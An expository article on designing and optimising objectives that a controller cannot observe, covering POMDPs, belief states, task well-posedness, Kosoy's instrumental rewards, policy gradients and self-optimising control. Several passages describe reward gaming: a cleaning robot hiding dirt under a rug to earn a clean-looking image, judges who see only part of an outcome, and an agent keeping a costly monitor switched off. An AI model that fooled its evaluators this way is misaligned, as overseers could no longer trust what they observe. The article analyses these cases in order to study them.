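# Specifying and optimising objectives that an agent cannot observe

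## What it means for a controller not to see its objective

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads its sensors and chooses an action. Thermostats, autopilots, warehouse robots and programs that recommend films are all controllers. People judge a controller by the results of its actions, but often its sensors don't measure the quantity they care about. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of an automated taxi, whose passengers want a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip. The taxi's sensors are cameras, sonar, a speedometer, GPS, an odometer, an accelerometer, engine sensors and a keyboard. The speedometer shows whether the trip is fast, and the accelerometer can hint at a rough ride, but none of the sensors measures comfort.

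A hidden objective is a performance objective that depends on a quantity the controller's sensors do not measure. *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives* (Schoppers and Shapiro, 1998) gives an early formulation, in which users score a system on factors such as safety and throughput whether or not the system can perceive them. How well a controller can optimise such an objective depends largely on who can observe the quantity, when they can observe it, and what resources this takes.

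### States, observations and beliefs

Several research communities work on this problem, and their terms differ. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) points out that what one community calls a controller, another calls an agent or a decision maker. Most of the shared vocabulary fits an example from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), in which a robot finds its way around a large office building.

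The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next and how good the outcome is. For the robot, it is the true position, such as the north-east corner of the fourth floor. An *action* is something the agent can do at one step, such as driving to the next junction. It may not have the intended effect, since the robot sometimes overshoots. An *observation* is the sensor reading at one step, such as "T-junction ahead", which may be wrong because some T-junctions look like L-junctions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed, such as "turn left at every T-junction".

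A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, perhaps +10 for reaching the mail room and −1 for any other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Usually the sum is discounted, meaning that a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the return. The agent's task is to maximise the expected return.

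If the robot always knew its state, this would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how agents learn by trial and error, describes it as a common simplification to assume that the observation reveals the state. Without that assumption, the model becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot in a building with two identical floors is in a POMDP because it reads "T-junction" on either floor and cannot tell from the reading alone which floor it is on.

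The robot can still remember its observations and actions so far. A *belief state* is the probability distribution over states given that history, for example 60% fourth floor and 40% seventh. Kaelbling and colleagues show how the belief state changes in a world of four squares in a row, with a star on square 3. The agent sees the star when it stands on that square, but squares 1, 2 and 4 look alike. It can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays put.

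Suppose the agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, moves east and sees no star. To find its new belief in a square, it adds up the probabilities of every way it could have arrived there. It could be on square 1 because it started there and slipped against the wall (1/3 × 0.1), or because it started on square 2 and slipped back (1/3 × 0.1), which gives a total of about 0.067. The same calculation gives 0.3 for square 2 and 0.3 for square 4. Square 3 gets zero because the agent would have seen the star there. Rescaling these values to add up to one gives beliefs of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for squares 1 to 4. After a second move east without a star, the beliefs are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to think it is at the eastern end, although square 4 still looks the same as squares 1 and 2.

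In symbols, after action a and observation o the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where T gives the probability of moving from s to s′, O gives the probability of the observation, and the denominator does the rescaling. A correctly computed belief state holds everything in the agent's past that bears on the present state, so a policy loses nothing by using the belief in place of the full record.

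The belief also lets the agent put a number on a reward it cannot see. The *true reward* is the value that the objective assigns to what happened, whether or not anyone sees it. The *perceived reward* is the expected true reward given what the agent has observed and done:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this "may seem strange", since the agent appears to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and of the sensors, so its probabilities are the true ones and the perceived reward is right on average. The defence is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct. An agent with a wrong model of its sensors can keep computing a high perceived reward while the true reward is low.

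### Rewards on states and rewards on observations

The function R(s, a) in that formula depends on the state and the action, not on observations. As Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*, an agent that does not know the state therefore does not know its reward either, so the usual POMDP model does not let actions depend on past rewards.

Work on learning tends to depart from this without comment. Sinha and Mahajan note that the literature on learning in POMDPs always implicitly includes the reward in the agent's observations. An agent that *plans* starts with the reward function R and a model of the world, so it can work out a good policy without ever seeing a reward. An agent that *learns* by trial and error starts with neither, and most learning algorithms need to observe rewards to work.

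Some papers instead define the reward on observations, as *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) does in its POMDPs, where the reward depends on the observation alone. An agent can always calculate such a reward from its own readings, however little it knows about the rest of the world. If a conveyor belt has a light beam across its exit, "one point each time something breaks the beam" is a reward on observations, while "one point for each undamaged parcel that leaves" is a reward on states. The second can't be calculated from the beam's readings, because crushed and undamaged parcels both break the beam.

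People nearly always mean the second kind. *Intelligent Agents* recommends scoring an agent on the states of its environment, because an agent scored on its own opinion of its performance could do perfectly by deluding itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) illustrates the point with an owner whose two dogs are out of sight. Hearing nothing, the owner believes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Their happiness is still one of the owner's motives. The owner evaluates it through a mental model of the house, shaped by past observations, and so has a reason to keep that model accurate. Hibbard's proposal for machines has the same form as the perceived reward. It averages the utility over the hidden histories that could lie behind the observations, weighted by their probability. An added difficulty is that Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so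 the designer must describe "dog" or "happy" before knowing how, or whether, the model will represent such things.

### An unseen quantity and an unknown rule

A controller can be unable to determine its score for two different reasons. One is that the scoring rule is known but its input is not visible. For example, a forklift's designers can specify that hitting a person is very bad, but the forklift cannot see a person behind the shelving. The office robot is in the same situation, since it has the function R and a model of the building and is uncertain only about its location.

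In the other case, the controller can see the input but not the rule. A thermostat may measure 19°C with perfect accuracy but have no information about whether the people in the room find that pleasant. Much of the theory of learning deals with this case. According to *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024), the usual assumption is that the agent knows a true representation of the state but still has to learn the reward function.

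The remedies differ too. A better sensor, or better inference from the existing sensors, helps with an unseen quantity but not with an unknown rule. Ratings from the people concerned help with an unknown rule, but they won't help a forklift detect who is behind the shelves.

The phrase "unobservable reward" can refer to either problem. Researchers have recently studied *monitored* Markov decision processes, in which a separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the agent sees its reward at a given step. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts these with POMDPs, in which the state is partly hidden. In a monitored process the agent sees the state, so if it also had the scoring rule, it could work out its expected reward without the monitor. But it doesn't know the rule and only occasionally sees a sample from it.

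User satisfaction usually involves both kinds of ignorance. A film service does not observe whether a subscriber laughed, dozed off or left the room. Even a camera in the living room would not show how the subscriber weighs a dull evening against a disturbing one. Evidence about one problem is hard to separate from evidence about the other. If the subscriber stops halfway, for example, the film may have been bad or the phone may have rung.

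### Who can see the quantity

Hidden objectives also differ in who has access to the quantity, which determines the methods a designer can use. Five cases cover most hidden objectives, and a single system can fall under several at once.

Sometimes only the designer can observe the objective, and only during training. A warehouse robot may observe only the aisle in front of it, while the simulator it trains in tracks every parcel and can compute throughput exactly. Sinha and Mahajan describe a family of methods that use this extra information. The learning algorithm includes a "critic", which estimates how good each action is from the full state of the simulation. The policy does not take the full state as input, so it still works without the simulator.

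In other systems the agent can look, but looking has drawbacks. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees its reward only when it accepts a fixed penalty. A hotel's booking program can ask guests whether they are satisfied, but each question annoys them a little. A plant can halt a production line to check for cracks, but loses throughput while it does. Looking may also require a detour. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) mentions rewards that become visible only when the agent presses a button, carries a special item or works in an area with the right instruments. Looking is not always worthwhile. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a corridor in which a button turns monitoring on, and the agent receives a penalty for as long as monitoring stays on. An agent that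 already knows where the prize is does best to walk to it with the monitor off, because it still receives the reward without seeing it.

A third possibility is that the agent receives its reward late. The dispatch office counts the day's orders after the shift ends, a guest fills in a survey a week after leaving, or an annual inspection finds corrosion that began in March. By then the agent has taken thousands of further actions, and it cannot tell from a single figure which actions mattered. Delayed rewards differ from the sparse rewards familiar from games, where most moves score zero and a win scores one. *Beyond Optimism* points out that a sparse reward is always observable. A chess program receives its zero right after the move, but a booking program has no score for its decision until the guest fills in the survey.

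Human judges may see only part of an outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of an agent's behaviour, developers fit a function called a *reward model* to those judgements, and the agent then optimises that function. Kazemipour and colleagues treat reward in RLHF as either present or absent, which describes when the human gives feedback but not how much that person could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models the judges as having their own sensors, so they receive only an observation that the state of the world produces, perhaps at random. Someone who rates a cleaning robot from video can see that the floor is clear but not what is under the rug. Similarly, a safety reviewer who reads an incident log sees only what the log records.

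Lastly, no experiment can reveal some quantities. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold. Left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can never observe which. The two possibilities produce exactly the same data however often the agent goes left. The researchers call a problem "unsolvable" if the agent can never determine even one of its rewards, because no learning method can then guarantee the best policy. The satisfaction of a customer who left without a word and never came back may be such a quantity.

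"Unsolvable" here means unsolvable by learning from experience alone. A planner that has the scoring rule and a sound model of the world can act as well as its sensors allow without ever seeing a reward. But that knowledge usually depends on someone having observed the quantity earlier.

### A heating controller

In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson recalls an energy management system at Apple that was meant to keep lights off in empty rooms. During hours when the building was expected to be empty, the system switched the lights off after a set interval, and one Saturday evening it did this while a father and his six-year-old daughter were there. The system could not observe whether people were present, so it used the clock as a *surrogate*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a hidden one.

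A heating controller for a single room is an example small enough to analyse completely. The room is either occupied or empty, and the controller cannot sense which. It can heat the room or leave it unheated. The owner's utilities for the four outcomes are as follows.

| | Heated | Unheated |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | +10 | −10 |
| Empty | −6 | 0 |

A warm occupant scores 10 and a cold one scores −10. Heating an empty room scores −6 because it wastes fuel, and leaving it cold scores 0.

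The controller's only instrument is a carbon dioxide sensor that reads "high" or "low". People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a high reading suggests that someone is there, but an open window or stale air can make the reading wrong. The room is occupied half the time. The sensor reads high with probability 0.8 when the room is occupied and 0.2 when it is empty.

Occupancy is the state, heating or not heating is the action, and the sensor's reading is the observation. The reward is defined on states, and the controller never receives it. The scoring rule is fully known, and only the quantity it scores is unseen. To get the 80% figure, someone must have observed occupancy directly, perhaps an installer who spent a week noting who was in the room. If the controller acts only on the current reading and does not randomise, it has four possible policies: always heat, never heat, heat when the reading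 is high, or heat when the reading is low.

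## Which objectives can be stated in terms of what an agent senses

The owner of the heated room cares whether it is occupied, but the controller has only its carbon dioxide readings and a record of its own actions. A designer might try to restate the owner's objective in those terms, for instance as "heat whenever the reading is high". Some objectives can be restated so that the new version agrees with the original on every possible run, but for others no such restatement exists.

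### Tasks as sets of traces

*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) gives a test for whether a translation can work. The *complete trace* of a robot's run is the endless record x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, … of every state x, action u and observation y. A *task* T is the set of complete traces that count as success. A *condenser* c is a function that discards information from a trace. One condenser keeps only the states, and another keeps only the actions and observations, which are all that the robot itself can record. Another turns the trace into a sequence of *information states*. An information state is the set of states the robot could be in, given its history so far, so it resembles a belief state without the probabilities.

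A task is *well-posed* under the condenser c if

c⁻¹(c(T)) = T.

Here c(T) is the set of shortened records that successful traces leave, and c⁻¹(c(T)) is the set of possible traces that leave one of those records. If c⁻¹(c(T)) contains a failure, that failure leaves the same record as some success, and the record alone is not enough to tell them apart.

The task "never leave an occupied room cold" is not well-posed in terms of a controller's readings and actions, because the same readings and actions can lead to success or failure. If the sensor reads low and the heating stays off, the controller succeeds when the room is empty but fails when someone is in it and the reading is wrong. This test for well-posedness ignores how likely a misreading is, so an error that happens once in a million readings is enough for a task to fail it. A controller can still do well on average at such an objective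 by maximising its perceived reward.

The paper's main example is a robot on a grid of lit and dark cells. The robot can turn 90° or move one cell forward, and both actions always work. It starts either in the bottom left facing east or in the top right facing west, and does not know which. Its light sensor reports "light" or "indeterminate" in a lit cell, and "dark" or "indeterminate" in a dark one. The task is to keep returning to a goal cell forever.

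This task is well-posed in terms of states, because the robot's positions determine how often it visits the goal, but it is not well-posed in terms of actions and observations. A half-turn of the grid swaps the two starting positions. Suppose the robot starts in the bottom left, drives to the goal and spins there forever, and the sensor happens to report "indeterminate" at every step. If it had started in the top right, the same actions would have taken it to the opposite cell, and it could have received the same readings. Unless the goal is at the exact centre, the first run succeeds and the second fails, even though their actions and observations are identical.

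Suppose the robot has a goal detector instead of the light sensor, and it reads 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere. The history contains infinitely many 1s exactly when the robot visits the goal infinitely often, so the task is well-posed in terms of actions and observations. It is also well-posed in terms of information states, because after a reading of 1 the robot can rule out every cell except the goal.

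Some tasks concern the readings themselves, and a list of states cannot express them. One is for the lit-grid robot to get a reading of "light" or "dark", which shows which side of the grid it is on. The same route could have produced only "indeterminate" readings, so the route alone does not show whether the robot succeeded. Sakçak and colleagues add two examples in a corridor of ten cells, where the robot moves left or right from an unknown starting cell. In one, the robot has no sensor and must visit the leftmost cell. In the other, a sensor gives the distance to the left-hand wall but sometimes adds a minus sign, and the task is to get a negative reading, which proves the sensor has made an error.

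| Task | Well-posed in states | In actions and observations | In information states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep revisiting the goal, with a goal detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep revisiting the goal, with only the light sensor | Yes | No | No |
| Get a reading that settles which side the robot is on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visit the left end of the corridor without a sensor | Yes | No | No |
| Get a negative distance reading | No | Yes | No |

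A task can fail the test and still be achievable. In the corridor without a sensor, a robot that starts in cell 1 and moves only right has visited the left end, while one that starts in cell 2 has not, even though their histories are identical. But a robot that moves left nine times reaches the left end from any starting cell. The designer can't state "visit the left end" exactly in terms of actions, but can state the stricter task "move left nine times in a row", which guarantees a visit.

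Robot designers often write tasks in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". If a task is not well-posed in some set of terms, no formula in those terms expresses it. Sakçak and colleagues also warn that a formula looks the same whether its symbols refer to the robot's true state or to the states it considers possible. "Eventually in cell 1" makes sense as an instruction about the robot's true position. But if it refers to possible positions, it becomes true as soon as the corridor robot takes one step left, because the robot might then be in cell 1.

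The robot can compute its information state from its history, so any task that is well-posed in information states is also well-posed in actions and observations. The paper also states a lemma that a task well-posed both in states and in actions and observations must be well-posed in information states. The proof sketch combines the states from one run with the actions and observations from another and assumes that the result is a possible run, but it may not be. For example, a robot without sensors is in one of two rooms, doesn't know which, and at each step either stays or switches rooms. "Never change rooms" is well-posed in both states and actions. But the information state is "either room" at every step, whether or not the robot has switched. A summary of where the robot might be now is enough for a reward that depends on the present state, but an objective about the whole run may need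 the full history.

### Rewards on single observations

Designers of learning agents usually write a reward function instead of a set of traces, and the simplest kind scores each observation by itself. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (Turner, 2019) argues that there may be no reward of this kind whose best policies do what the designer wants. Turner imagines a nearly ideal reward function that gives each image from the agent's camera the rating a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. Even this person could not rate a completely black image without knowing what else was happening, and an image of people dying might be real or an expert forgery. Very different states can produce the same observation, as with the light beam on the conveyor belt.

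Turner's other example is a reward that increases with the number of blue pixels in the image. If the agent can find a way to show itself a solid blue image forever, it will earn more than by looking at blue objects, which is what the reward might seem to encourage. Whether it can do this depends on how the world responds to its actions, so you can't tell what the reward encourages from the reward function alone.

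Sometimes no reward based on single images can make an agent prefer the intended behaviour. Suppose a designer wants a cleaning robot to scrub a dirty floor, which takes two steps, but the robot can also leave the dirt or pull a rug over it in one step. Its camera shows either a dirty floor or a clean-looking one, so the designer can choose only two numbers, the reward for each image. If the clean-looking image earns more, the robot does best to use the rug, because it gets that image a step sooner. If the dirty image earns more, it does best to leave the dirt. If both images earn the same, it has no reason to prefer any of the three options.

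The argument applies only if the agent is far-sighted and can work out the best policy, since a short-sighted agent might just turn towards the nearest blue object. The world must also be partially observable, and the reward must be *Markovian*, which here means that it depends only on the current observation. Turner thinks that the argument still holds if the reward depends on the last few observations together, but that the problem is probably less severe when observations are rich in detail.

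If the agent sees the full state, the difficulty largely goes away. A designer who wants one particular policy, with a fixed action in each state, can give a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markovian reward even in a fully visible world. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". A Markovian reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and any policy that chooses from those sets is optimal. So if always going north and always going south are both optimal, switching between them is also optimal. The designer can fix this by adding the agent's first direction to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a similar fix, in which a richer state removes a known counterexample.

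Turner has since marked the essay "No longer endorsed". Turner's later essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why. It argues that a reward given during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than giving the agent a goal. This is an objection to treating a trained agent as if it pursued its reward. It does not affect the cleaning example, which concerns only which policy scores highest, and that matters for any agent that calculates its best policy from a reward function. Experiments are needed to find out how closely trained agents resemble such an agent.

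Grading whole histories can avoid this problem. Turner notes that it does not apply to methods in which people compare stretches of behaviour instead of single images. But a history helps only if it separates success from failure, which is the test of well-posedness. A history of images alone would not help the cleaning robot's designer, because the robot could wait one step and then pull the rug, producing the same images as scrubbing. A history that includes the robot's actions separates the two. Even that history would not be enough if scrubbing sometimes pushed dirt under the rug by accident.

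The designer can also define the reward on the agent's model of the world, as Hibbard proposed with the two dogs. A good model can include the dirt under the rug. But the agent may later replace its model, and a goal written in terms of the old model's objects may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. More data won't necessarily show which model is right. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs POMDPs with different dynamics that produce the same distribution of observations whatever the agent does.

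### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, looks for a kind of reward that an agent can learn about without seeing it at every step. The essay begins with a case in which learning is impossible. The world has a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. The agent has two actions, a₊ and a₋, and every state produces the same observation. Under one hypothesis, a₊ always leads to the good state and a₋ to the bad one, and under the other, the effects are swapped. The agent knows what each state is worth, and no mistake is permanent, because it can reach either the good or the bad state from anywhere in one step. But its observations never change, so it can never find out which hypothesis is true.

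If the two hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns 1/2 per step on average. With a discount of γ = 0.9, that adds up to 5. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 1/2 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a total of 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is the agent's *regret*, the expected return it loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. The perceived reward is 1/2 at every step whatever the agent does, so an agent scored on it appears to have no regret.

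Giving the agent outside knowledge of its environment would solve the problem, as it does for any planner with a sound model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that an agent also needs such knowledge to be optimal across a suitable range of goals. When those goals refer to hidden states, the agent must know the probabilities with which its actions change the world, even if it observes nothing.

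Kosoy blames the failure on the reward function, which gives different values to two states that the agent cannot distinguish by any experiment. Kosoy proposes defining states by their observable consequences instead. An *instrumental state* specifies how likely each observation is after every future sequence of actions and observations. If two situations give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state. The good and bad states of the unlearnable example therefore merge into one, and a reward on instrumental states cannot give them different values. Such a reward also avoids de Blanc's problem, because each state of any model that predicts observations corresponds to an instrumental state.

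An *instrumental reward function* is a function R from instrumental states to numbers that is affine and continuous. *Affine* means that

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν)

for any instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p. In other words, the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards of its parts. Suppose that μ is a box certain to contain a paperclip and ν is a box certain to contain none. A fair coin toss between the two boxes gives exactly the same observations as a single box with a 50% chance of containing a paperclip, so all experiments treat them alike. The reward must treat them alike too. The chance of finding a paperclip passes this test, because it is 1/2 in both cases. The square of that chance does not, because it gives 1/4 for the single box, while the average over the two certain boxes is 1/2.

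*Continuous* means, roughly, that differences in the distant future have little effect on the reward. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) uses a similar condition for objectives on infinite histories. Under this condition, a long enough finite initial part of the history determines the objective's score to within any chosen margin, so an agent can learn to pursue the objective from finite runs.

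Kosoy's central theorem connects these rewards with experiments. An experiment consists of a policy that eventually stops in every environment and a rule that gives its record a score within fixed limits. The expected score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 has an experiment whose score is an *unbiased* estimate of the reward, meaning that it is right on average.

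In the box example, if the reward is the chance that opening the box would reveal a paperclip, the experiment is to open the box and score 1 for a paperclip and 0 otherwise. Some rewards depend on the results of two actions that the agent cannot both take. Suppose the box has two windows, opening either one ruins what is behind the other, and the reward is the average of the chances of seeing a paperclip through each. The agent can toss a coin to choose a window and then score what it sees. Kosoy's proof uses the same idea for rewards that depend on an unlimited future. The experiment has a random length, and long experiments have small probabilities. This works because continuity limits how much the distant future can affect the reward.

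An unbiased score may still be far off in any one experiment. It also estimates the reward as it stood when the experiment began, and the experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside move manipulators that shape scrap metal, mice inside cause damage, and sounds give only hints about the result. The agent can open a shutter to see the metal, but this also makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin the shape. It has to look occasionally to learn which lever movements work, but must keep the shutter closed most of the time to make paperclips and preserve them. It therefore earns most of its reward without observing it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler case of the same problem, in which the agent incurs a fixed penalty to see its reward.

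The designer still has to write the reward function. Kosoy considers starting with a reward defined on one model of the world and extending it to all instrumental states, perhaps by choosing the extension with the shortest description, but leaves open whether this would work. Another option is to let the reward depend on the observed history as well as on the instrumental state, but the agent must then remember its history to estimate the reward. Any policy is also optimal for some such reward, so we then learn little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it is optimal.

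### What the regret bound assumes

Kosoy also proves a limit on how much an agent loses while it learns in a more restricted setting, where the agent sees the full state but does not know how its actions change that state. For example, suppose a robot sorts solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It knows the scoring rule and sees the colour, size and position of every ball, but it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier, so it cannot work out its score until it has weighed some balls.

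The agent in the proof starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about how the world works. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, runs the experiment that estimates the reward, and then draws again. The bound on its regret needs the following assumptions:

- The sets of states and actions are finite.
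- The agent has a suitable experiment for every state, and its expected length stays below a fixed limit.
- There are no *traps*, which are mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can earn.
- The regret is an average over the agent's prior, so the bound promises nothing about any single environment.

As γ approaches 1 and the agent gives more weight to the distant future, the bound on average regret per step shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1 − γ. When the agent can see its reward, the corresponding bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore requires a horizon about a thousand times longer if the reward is hidden, and about a hundred times longer if it is visible.

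A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose the agent spends k of its n steps on experiments that yield no reward. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√k, so it loses about n/√k over the whole run. The total loss, k + n/√k, is smallest when k is close to n^(2/3), and is then also about n^(2/3). An agent that sees its reward as it works does not need separate experiments, and its total loss grows roughly as √n.

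The same rates appear in the theory of *partial monitoring*, which studies repeated decisions in which the agent sees a signal instead of its loss. Unlike Kosoy's agent, the agent in these games faces the same situation in every round. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) sorts the games with finitely many actions into four classes. In "trivial" games one action is always best, so there is no regret. In "easy" games regret grows at about √n, and in "hard" games at about n^(2/3). In "hopeless" games it grows in proportion to n, as it does in Kosoy's unlearnable example. The class depends on which actions give the agent the information it needs to compare losses. In easy games, the signals from two neighbouring actions are enough to compare their losses. In hard games the agent may have to take some other action, much as the sorting robot has to stop and weigh a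 ball. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) formalises this comparison with a "witness function", which recovers the difference between two actions' losses from the signals of all the actions and serves the same purpose as the scoring rule in Kosoy's experiments.

Kosoy's bound covers the sorting robot but not the shuttered box, because the box hides part of the state. Kosoy leaves hidden states to later work. The bound's leading term also omits the agent's losses while it learns how the world works, which appear in a smaller term. Kosoy warns that this smaller term could matter in practice, since a realistic model may have an enormous number of states.

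### Outcomes after the agent's own destruction

People sometimes want a machine to sacrifice itself. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. The purpose of the action is the person's survival, which the robot will no longer exist to observe.

An instrumental reward cannot easily express the goal of saving a person even if the robot is destroyed. Kosoy's agents receive observations forever, so the simplest way to represent destruction is a special observation that repeats endlessly. All futures in which the robot is destroyed then share one instrumental state and one reward, whether the person lived or died. Destruction is also usually a trap, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the regret bound.

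Kosoy considers letting the agent become a "ghost" in its own model. The ghost keeps receiving observations of the world, but its actions have no effect. A robot with a camera might predict what the camera would have shown after the robot was destroyed. Different futures would then have different rewards, but Kosoy thinks the idea is too fragile to rely on. A designer could instead define many destroyed states that look identical but have different rewards. This brings back rewards that no experiment can reveal, so there is no longer any guarantee that the agent can learn.

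The approach Kosoy finds most promising adds an external advisor who can act on the agent's behalf and knows which actions are traps. The agent would estimate its reward through safe experiments while it exists, and would rely on the advisor's judgement about outcomes after its destruction. Kosoy expects that a regret bound is possible but does not prove one. Such an agent would also help with its own shutdown if the advisor favoured shutting it down. More recently, *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* (2025) makes an agent's reward depend on which computations run in the world instead of on its actions and observations. Such a reward could in principle rank outcomes that the agent does not survive to see.

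## Optimising with information that only the designer has

A factory manager can count the parcels that leave a conveyor line even if the line's controller cannot detect a jam. The designer can use this count to shape the controller's behaviour before it starts work, and can often get the count from a model or simulator instead of the real line. The finished controller then follows a policy already checked against the true objective, and doesn't need to receive a score.

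### The gradient of an unseen score

*Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives* applies this idea to systems that move at random between separate states. Schoppers and Shapiro calculate how small changes in the transitions that the controller influences would affect the users' average score over time. The designer then adjusts the controller to raise that average and repeats the calculation. Shapiro later worked on the related problem of aligning an agent's reward with a person's utility.

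*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) derives in full the standard formula for the gradient of a long-run average. For a fixed controller policy, let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities between states. Suppose the system spends a fixed share of its time in each state in the long run, wherever it started. These shares form a row vector p, which satisfies p = pP. If the column vector r holds the score of each state, the long-run average score is J = pr.

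A small change in the policy changes P by dP and p by dp. Differentiating p = pP gives

dp (I − P) = p dP,

where I is the identity matrix. This does not yet determine dp, because I − P has no inverse. But the shares always add up to one, so the entries of dp add up to zero. We can therefore add to I − P a matrix 1p, in which every row is p, without changing the left-hand side. The new matrix has an inverse, Z = (I − P + 1p)⁻¹, which gives

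dJ = p dP Z r.

The product Zr assigns a long-run value to each state. *Perturbation Analysis*, a textbook chapter, explains these values by imagining two copies of the system that start in different states and follow the same probabilities. The copies eventually reach the same state at the same time, and from then on their expected future scores are equal. The difference in value between the two starting states is the expected difference in the copies' total scores up to that point. The formula combines how often the system is in a state, how the new policy changes the jumps from there, and how much each jump changes the long-run value.

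Suppose a running line jams with probability a = 0.1 per step, and a jammed line clears with probability b = 0.3 per step. The line delivers one parcel per step, but only while it is running. The controller cannot sense when the line jams or clears. In the long run, the line is running for a fraction b/(a + b) = 0.75 of the time, so its average throughput is 0.75 parcels per step.

If one copy of the line starts out running and another starts out jammed, the difference between their chances of running is multiplied by 1 − a − b = 0.6 at each step. The copy that starts out running therefore delivers, on average, 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 more parcels. A higher jam probability a does harm only while the line is running, which is 75% of the time, so the slope of throughput in a is −0.75 × 2.5 = −1.875. A higher clearing probability b helps only while the line is jammed, which is the other 25%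 of the time, so the slope in b is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625.

Lowering a by 0.01 therefore gains about 0.019 parcels per step, while raising b by 0.01 gains about 0.006. For equal changes in probability, preventing jams raises throughput three times as much as clearing them faster. Equal proportional changes have the same effect, because throughput depends only on the ratio of a to b. Either halving a or doubling b raises throughput to about 0.857. The designer also needs to know how hard each change is to achieve. If shaking the feed chute prevents jams, the designer can use the slopes to set how often the controller shakes it, using a timer.

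Solving the formula exactly is practical only for systems with few states. Glynn (1986), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Stationary Probabilities of a Markov Chain*, surveyed numerical methods for such gradients and introduced one that estimates them by simulation. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm, GPOMDP, does not need to know the underlying state. The controller chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its observation and on adjustable parameters. After each action, the algorithm computes which parameter changes would have made that action more likely. It adds these to a running total, which it first multiplies by a factor β so that older steps count less. The average of this total times the current reward, taken over all steps, approximates the gradient. A β close to 1 accounts better for the delayed effects of actions but makes the estimate noisier.

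In GPOMDP, the reward depends on the state, but the policy uses only observations. Someone has to supply the reward during training, but the trained controller doesn't need it. Following the gradient may lead to a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would do better.

### Holding the right measurement constant

Chemical engineers face a similar problem, because the most profitable way to run a plant depends on disturbances, such as changes in the raw material, that the instruments may not measure. *Self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2000) defines the *loss* as the difference between the actual operating cost and the lowest cost possible under the same disturbances. No instrument measures this loss, because nobody observes the lowest possible cost. Control is *self-optimising* if holding certain measured variables at constant values keeps the loss acceptable.

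Skogestad gives the example of baking a cake. The baker cannot see whether the inside is done, but the oven can hold the temperature given in the recipe. The recipe writer did the optimising earlier, presumably by cutting open and tasting other cakes.

Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, in *Self-Optimizing Control*, describe how engineers find such variables. They use a model of the plant offline to work out the best operation under many disturbances, then look for a function of the measurements whose best value hardly changes from one disturbance to another. An ordinary feedback controller holds that function constant. The ideal choice would be the mathematical conditions for an optimum, but these usually contain unmeasured quantities, so engineers look for a surrogate.

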